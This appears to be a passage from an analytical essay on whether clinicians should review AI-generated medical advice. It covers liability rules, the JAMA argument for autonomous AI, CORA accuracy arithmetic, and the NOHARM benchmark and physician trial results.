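Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) reports that the question of who is liable for AI errors in medicine remains largely unaddressed. Until courts or legislatures decide otherwise, ordinary negligence rules apply. A patient generally has to show that the clinician's care fell below the standard of a reasonable clinician and that this caused harm. Signing an AI-drafted note or sending an AI-drafted message does not make the AI responsible for it. The clinician's employer may have to pay the damages, and the NHS guidance on scribes warns NHS organisations that they could be liable for claims arising from AI products.

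Like the definition of over-reliance, this test depends on whether the clinician could reasonably have spotted the error. If a reasonable doctor would have noticed that a draft failed to address the signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, the doctor who sent it may be negligent. The doctor could reply that most physicians in an experiment missed the same kind of error. That might help, but courts can find a practice careless even if it is common.

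If no reasonable doctor would have caught the error, a claim against the reviewer should fail, and the patient would have to seek compensation from the company that made the tool. But Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) point out in *First, do NOHARM* that developers expect physicians to check every output and take responsibility for it. The company could therefore disclaim responsibility for an injury even when the doctor was not careless. A 2024 EU directive on product liability partly addresses this by treating software as a product. If defective software goes on sale after 9 December 2026, patients can claim against its maker without proving negligence, though they still have to prove the defect and the harm.

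Making the reviewing clinicians liable gives them a reason to check carefully, but it does not give them more time or make errors easier to see. It may also encourage under-reliance, if clinicians think they are more likely to be blamed for following wrong AI advice than for ignoring correct advice. The hospital sets the workload and the company designs the software, so both can reduce missed errors in ways the clinicians cannot.

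### The argument for keeping a physician in charge

The AMA insists that physicians must stay in the loop. It calls AI "augmented intelligence" to stress that the technology should assist them. In a framework published with the Digital Medicine Society in August 2026, it says that tasks will change but physicians' lasting responsibilities, including human connection, clinical judgement and responsible use of technology, will not. The American College of Physicians (ACP), which represents specialists in internal medicine, similarly says that AI should support physicians' decisions and not replace them.

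One reason to keep clinician review is that physicians have context an LLM lacks. A physician can see that a patient is frightened, knows that she stopped taking her last prescription because of the cost, and can examine her again if something seems wrong. An LLM has only what somebody has typed or recorded, so it cannot detect an error caused by a missing fact, such as a heart murmur that nobody entered. This may be why the trained physicians in Lahore did better than GPT-4o in about a third of cases.

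The other argument for requiring clinician review is accountability, since a harmed patient can demand an explanation from a doctor, complain to a medical board or sue. The AMA's chief executive, John Whyte, told Axios that medicine is more than a diagnostic test, and doubted that people with chest pain would want an LLM to treat them in the emergency room. Patients' preferences are a good reason to offer them a doctor, but they are not evidence that the doctor would catch the AI's mistakes.

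Both organisations have an obvious interest in preserving physicians' role. The argument from context is strong when the reviewing doctor has just examined the patient, but weak when the doctor signs off on AI recommendations using the same record the AI read.

### The argument for AI alone

Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla argue the opposite in *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, published in JAMA in August 2026. Emanuel is a bioethicist and former White House health adviser. Neal Khosla is chief executive of Curai Health, and Vinod Khosla has investments in Curai, OpenAI and other AI ventures, so both stand to gain if the argument succeeds.

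They say that generative AI already matches or beats physicians at five cognitive tasks: gathering information from patients, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, and managing chronic disease. They argue that once AI alone is consistently better than a human alone, it also does better than the two together, so a physician who is there to correct its errors would probably make results worse. They predict that autonomous AI will be ready for some clinical workflows, maybe many, by 2030.

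Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) describes two mechanisms behind this. One is algorithm aversion, people's tendency to override algorithmic advice even after learning it is more accurate than they are. About 75% of studies on the subject have found it, and it is strongest among highly trained experts. The other is deskilling, though the evidence for it from colonoscopy is mixed.

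Some arithmetic shows how a reviewer can do harm. Suppose the AI is right in a share *a* of cases. The reviewer corrects a share *d* of its wrong answers and replaces a share *f* of its right answers with wrong ones. Review changes overall accuracy by

$$(1-a)\,d-a\,f$$

The study of CORA by Chanda and colleagues provides numbers for this. CORA was right in 644 of 736 decisions and wrong in 92. Physicians ended up with the right answer in 31 of the 92 decisions where CORA was wrong (34%), but with a wrong answer in 67 of the 644 where it was right (10%). The effect of putting physicians in charge was therefore

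$$\frac{31-67}{736}\approx -4.9\ \text{percentage points}$$

Physicians were three times as likely to correct a wrong answer from CORA as to change a right one to a wrong one. CORA gave seven right answers for every wrong one, so review would have improved accuracy only if physicians had been more than seven times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to change a right one. The ratio needed rises with the AI's accuracy, which makes it harder for a reviewer to help.

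The argument by Emanuel and colleagues is mainly about under-reliance, because review makes results worse when clinicians reject the AI's right answers. A reviewer who over-relies on the AI and accepts everything wastes time but leaves its accuracy unchanged.

However, the calculation counts every answer equally. The 31 rescued answers could outweigh the 67 spoiled ones if the errors physicians caught were, on average, more than about twice as serious as the ones they introduced. A reviewer who often makes minor changes but occasionally prevents a death may be worth keeping, even if average accuracy falls.

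### The evidence on humans and AI together

The broadest support for the essay's central claim comes from a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments on humans working with AI, at least 20 of them in medicine. Adding a human significantly reduced performance when the AI alone was better than the human alone, but the combination outperformed both when the human alone was better. A 2025 review of 52 clinical studies found that physicians with AI did not outperform the AI alone.

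These findings are relevant but not conclusive. The meta-analysis covered studies published between January 2020 and June 2023, so most of its experiments probably involved older AI that gave a single prediction. An LLM can generate explanations and respond to objections, which could improve the combined performance or make its wrong answers more persuasive. The average also includes many ways of combining people and AI, including poor ones. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, where GPT-4 compared its opinion with the physician's, neither group of physicians scored significantly differently from the AI alone. Even where the combination is worse than the AI alone, it may be better than the physician alone, which is the relevant comparison for a hospital that cannot legally let AI act by itself.

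The essay's other evidence compares AI with physicians directly. According to Medical Economics, it includes these studies:

| System | Test | AI | Physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's AMIE | 159 simulated consultations, share of favourable ratings for drawing out the patient's complaint | 97% | 50% |
| OpenAI's o3 | Correct diagnosis ranked first in complex published cases | 60% of 377 | 15.9% of 302 |
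| Microsoft's diagnostic system | 56 difficult cases with a limited budget for tests | About four times as many correct diagnoses, at 19.1% lower cost | – |
| Voice-based AI for insulin doses | Randomised trial, median time to reach the best dose | 15 days | More than 56 days |

Only the insulin trial involved treating real patients, and it measured how quickly they reached the right dose, not whether they had fewer complications. In the Microsoft study, physicians worked without the colleagues, textbooks and internet they would use in practice. Such tests also use deliberately hard cases that doctors rarely see. An AI that recognises many more rare diseases than doctors do could be no better than they are at diagnosing ordinary chest pain.

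Emanuel and colleagues acknowledge several of these limits. Most of their evidence comes from simulations, a few recent studies found physicians equal to AI or better, and LLMs still behave unpredictably when testers try to mislead them. They also note that rules on liability and payment make it hard to test AI alone in real clinics. As a result, the evidence that would settle the argument is hard to collect while the law requires review. The supplement to *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026) similarly concludes from the wider literature that LLMs can match or outperform clinicians on selected reasoning tasks, but that most of the studies use simulated cases and do not establish safety in real care.

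In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, Ranji draws on decades of efforts to improve hospital care to argue that doing better on something measurable, such as following a guideline, does not always make patients healthier. His example is the Kenyan trial of AI Consult, which improved the records without a clear effect on treatment failure. The same trial could also support dropping clinician review, because officers often did not act on good alerts. It cannot show what would have happened if the AI's advice had taken effect without them.

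The essay also uses chess as an analogy. A computer beat the world champion in 1997, and by 2017 AI alone was better than the best teams of humans and computers. But a chess program has complete information about the board, and the result is clear as soon as the game ends. A medical AI may lack the most important fact about the patient, and it may take months for anyone to discover that its advice was wrong.

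### NOHARM and the things an answer leaves out

Wu and colleagues' NOHARM test comes closer to the questions that doctors ask an AI in practice. It uses 100 cases based on messages in which Stanford primary care physicians asked specialists for advice. The researchers altered details to protect patients' privacy and added missing information. For each case, three doctors rated possible actions, 4,249 in total, by how much good or harm each would do. The researchers counted errors of both omission and commission, and called an error severe only if all three doctors rated it so.

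The latest version, tested mostly in May and June 2026, covers 20 notable LLMs and four medical tools that retrieve literature. Following a system's advice exactly could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. Even the worst system was safer than doing nothing, which could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases. The four retrieval tools had the lowest error rates, and the differences between them were not statistically significant.

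Performance also fell when the researchers added or changed details that should not have affected the advice, such as an unrelated past illness. This happened with every model, though less with the retrieval tools.

The main score combines two quantities. Precision is the share of a system's recommendations that were appropriate, and recall is the share of the appropriate actions that it recommended, with more serious items counting for more:

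$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

A severe item counts 24 times as much as a mild one, and a moderate item eight times. Suppose a case requires one action whose omission would be severe, two whose omission would be moderate and four whose omission would be mild, for a total weight of 24 + 16 + 4 = 44. A plan with every action except the severe one has a recall of 20/44, or 45%. If it contains nothing inappropriate, a reader checking it line by line would find no mistakes, and its precision is 100%, but its score is 0.63.

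Omissions are a serious problem for rules that rely on review. A reviewer can notice a false statement in the text, but to catch an omission they have to know what the answer should have contained, and often they asked the AI because they didn't know. Writing down a plan before reading the answer might help, and less experienced clinicians could use a checklist for common problems.

The error rates do not predict how many patients would be harmed. Wu and colleagues say the LLM that graded the answers was strict and often counted an action as missing when the answer only implied it. Many omissions concerned counselling or follow-up, which a real doctor might arrange without advice. The cases were also difficult enough that a doctor had consulted a specialist. Several authors consult for AI companies, including Google DeepMind and Meta.

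### What 101 physicians did with GPT-5.4

Wu and colleagues also ran a randomised trial with 101 US physicians in general fields, such as family and emergency medicine. Each physician wrote management plans for six NOHARM cases: two with conventional resources and no AI, two with access to GPT-5.4, and two with any resource they liked, including AI. The order varied, so practice or tiredness could not explain the differences. The trial produced 606 plans, 202 per condition.

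Physicians scored only modestly higher when they had access to AI, and those who used it still scored below leading LLMs working alone. This fits the argument for letting AI work alone. But many physicians seem to have barely used the tool. The researchers analysed chats with GPT-5.4 from only 72 of the 101 physicians, who sent an average of 1.8 messages per case. Physicians who used AI scored considerably higher than those who did not, though the users may also have been more skilled or had easier cases.

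Much of the benefit was lost because physicians often left out of their plans appropriate actions that GPT-5.4 had recommended in the chats. Physicians also included appropriate actions that GPT-5.4 had missed. The researchers calculated that if physicians had added all of GPT-5.4's recommendations to their own plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than either the physicians or GPT-5.4 as the physicians had used it.

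This complicates the claim that a physician can only make a better AI's answers worse. In the CORA study, physicians had to choose one answer, so keeping a wrong one meant rejecting CORA's right one. A management plan can include contributions from both, and a physician who adds a missing test without deleting anything useful improves it. A software tool could therefore start from the combined plan and require a reason for each deletion. That would probably reduce omissions, but it might also lead to more unnecessary tests, and NOHARM's ratings do not account for cost.

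The combined score is a calculation, and nobody has shown that physicians would achieve it. It assumes they would add every AI suggestion, including the bad ones, which in these cases lowered the score less than the good ones raised it. With a less accurate model, or one whose errors were mainly harmful recommendations, adding every suggestion could be dangerous.

Other AI systems can do some of the reviewing. When one model checked another's answer, results improved if the final reviewer was a strong model. Models scored 2.6 percentage points higher when they reviewed another model's work than when they reviewed their own. Like the panel that rated ChatGPT's advice in Lahore, AI reviewers cannot catch errors that the models share or supply a fact that nobody entered.

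### Matching the review to the task

The evidence doesn't support requiring a clinician to sign off on every output, or removing clinicians from all five tasks in the JAMA essay. The value of review depends largely on whether the AI alone has proved better than clinicians at the task, and on whether the reviewer has information that the AI lacks. The table applies these two questions to four tasks.

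| Task | Has AI alone proved better? | What the reviewer can add | Sensible form of review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing a new inpatient with fever | Not with real patients | A lot, from examining the patient | The doctor records a diagnosis first, then compares it with the AI's |
| Answering a question outside the doctor's field | Not for every field | Little | The doctor checks the source or asks a specialist |
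| Planning tests and follow-up for a referred patient | In simulated cases | Some, such as what the patient can afford or has refused | The doctor adds missing steps and gives a reason for each deletion |
| Adjusting insulin doses from home readings | In one trial, for speed | Little in routine cases | Staff audit a sample, and unusual readings go to a doctor |

These are judgements, and a hospital should test them before relying on them. It could randomly assign routine cases to AI with clinician review or AI alone, beginning where errors are easy to reverse. It could then compare patients' health as well as accuracy. Where review produced worse results, its supporters would have to show another benefit, such as accountability.

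Auditing a sample, as in the last row, is sometimes called keeping a human *on* the loop instead of in it. Wu and colleagues expect health systems to move toward this because nobody can keep reading every output as the volume grows. But the sample has to be large. If 1% of outputs contain a serious error, an audit of 100 has a 37% chance of finding none (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37), while an audit of 300 has a 5% chance. Auditors would also have to look for omissions. Even then, most errors would be found only after they had reached patients.

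In most places, the law is not ready for AI care without clinician review. epocrates, a medical reference service, notes that regulation and liability assume a supervising human, and that insurers have no way to pay for care without one. Emanuel told Chief Healthcare Executive (2026) that refusing to accept AI's widening role delays the discussion of how to use it and pay for it. Regulators have begun to consider alternatives. In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on evaluating generative AI devices in much the same way as physicians. Axios reports that autonomous AI care could soon grow quickly in Utah with little regulation. If regulators start examining AI as they examine doctors, they could also examine the clinicians who review its output, by testing how many of the AI's errors they catch and how many of its correct answers they change to wrong ones.
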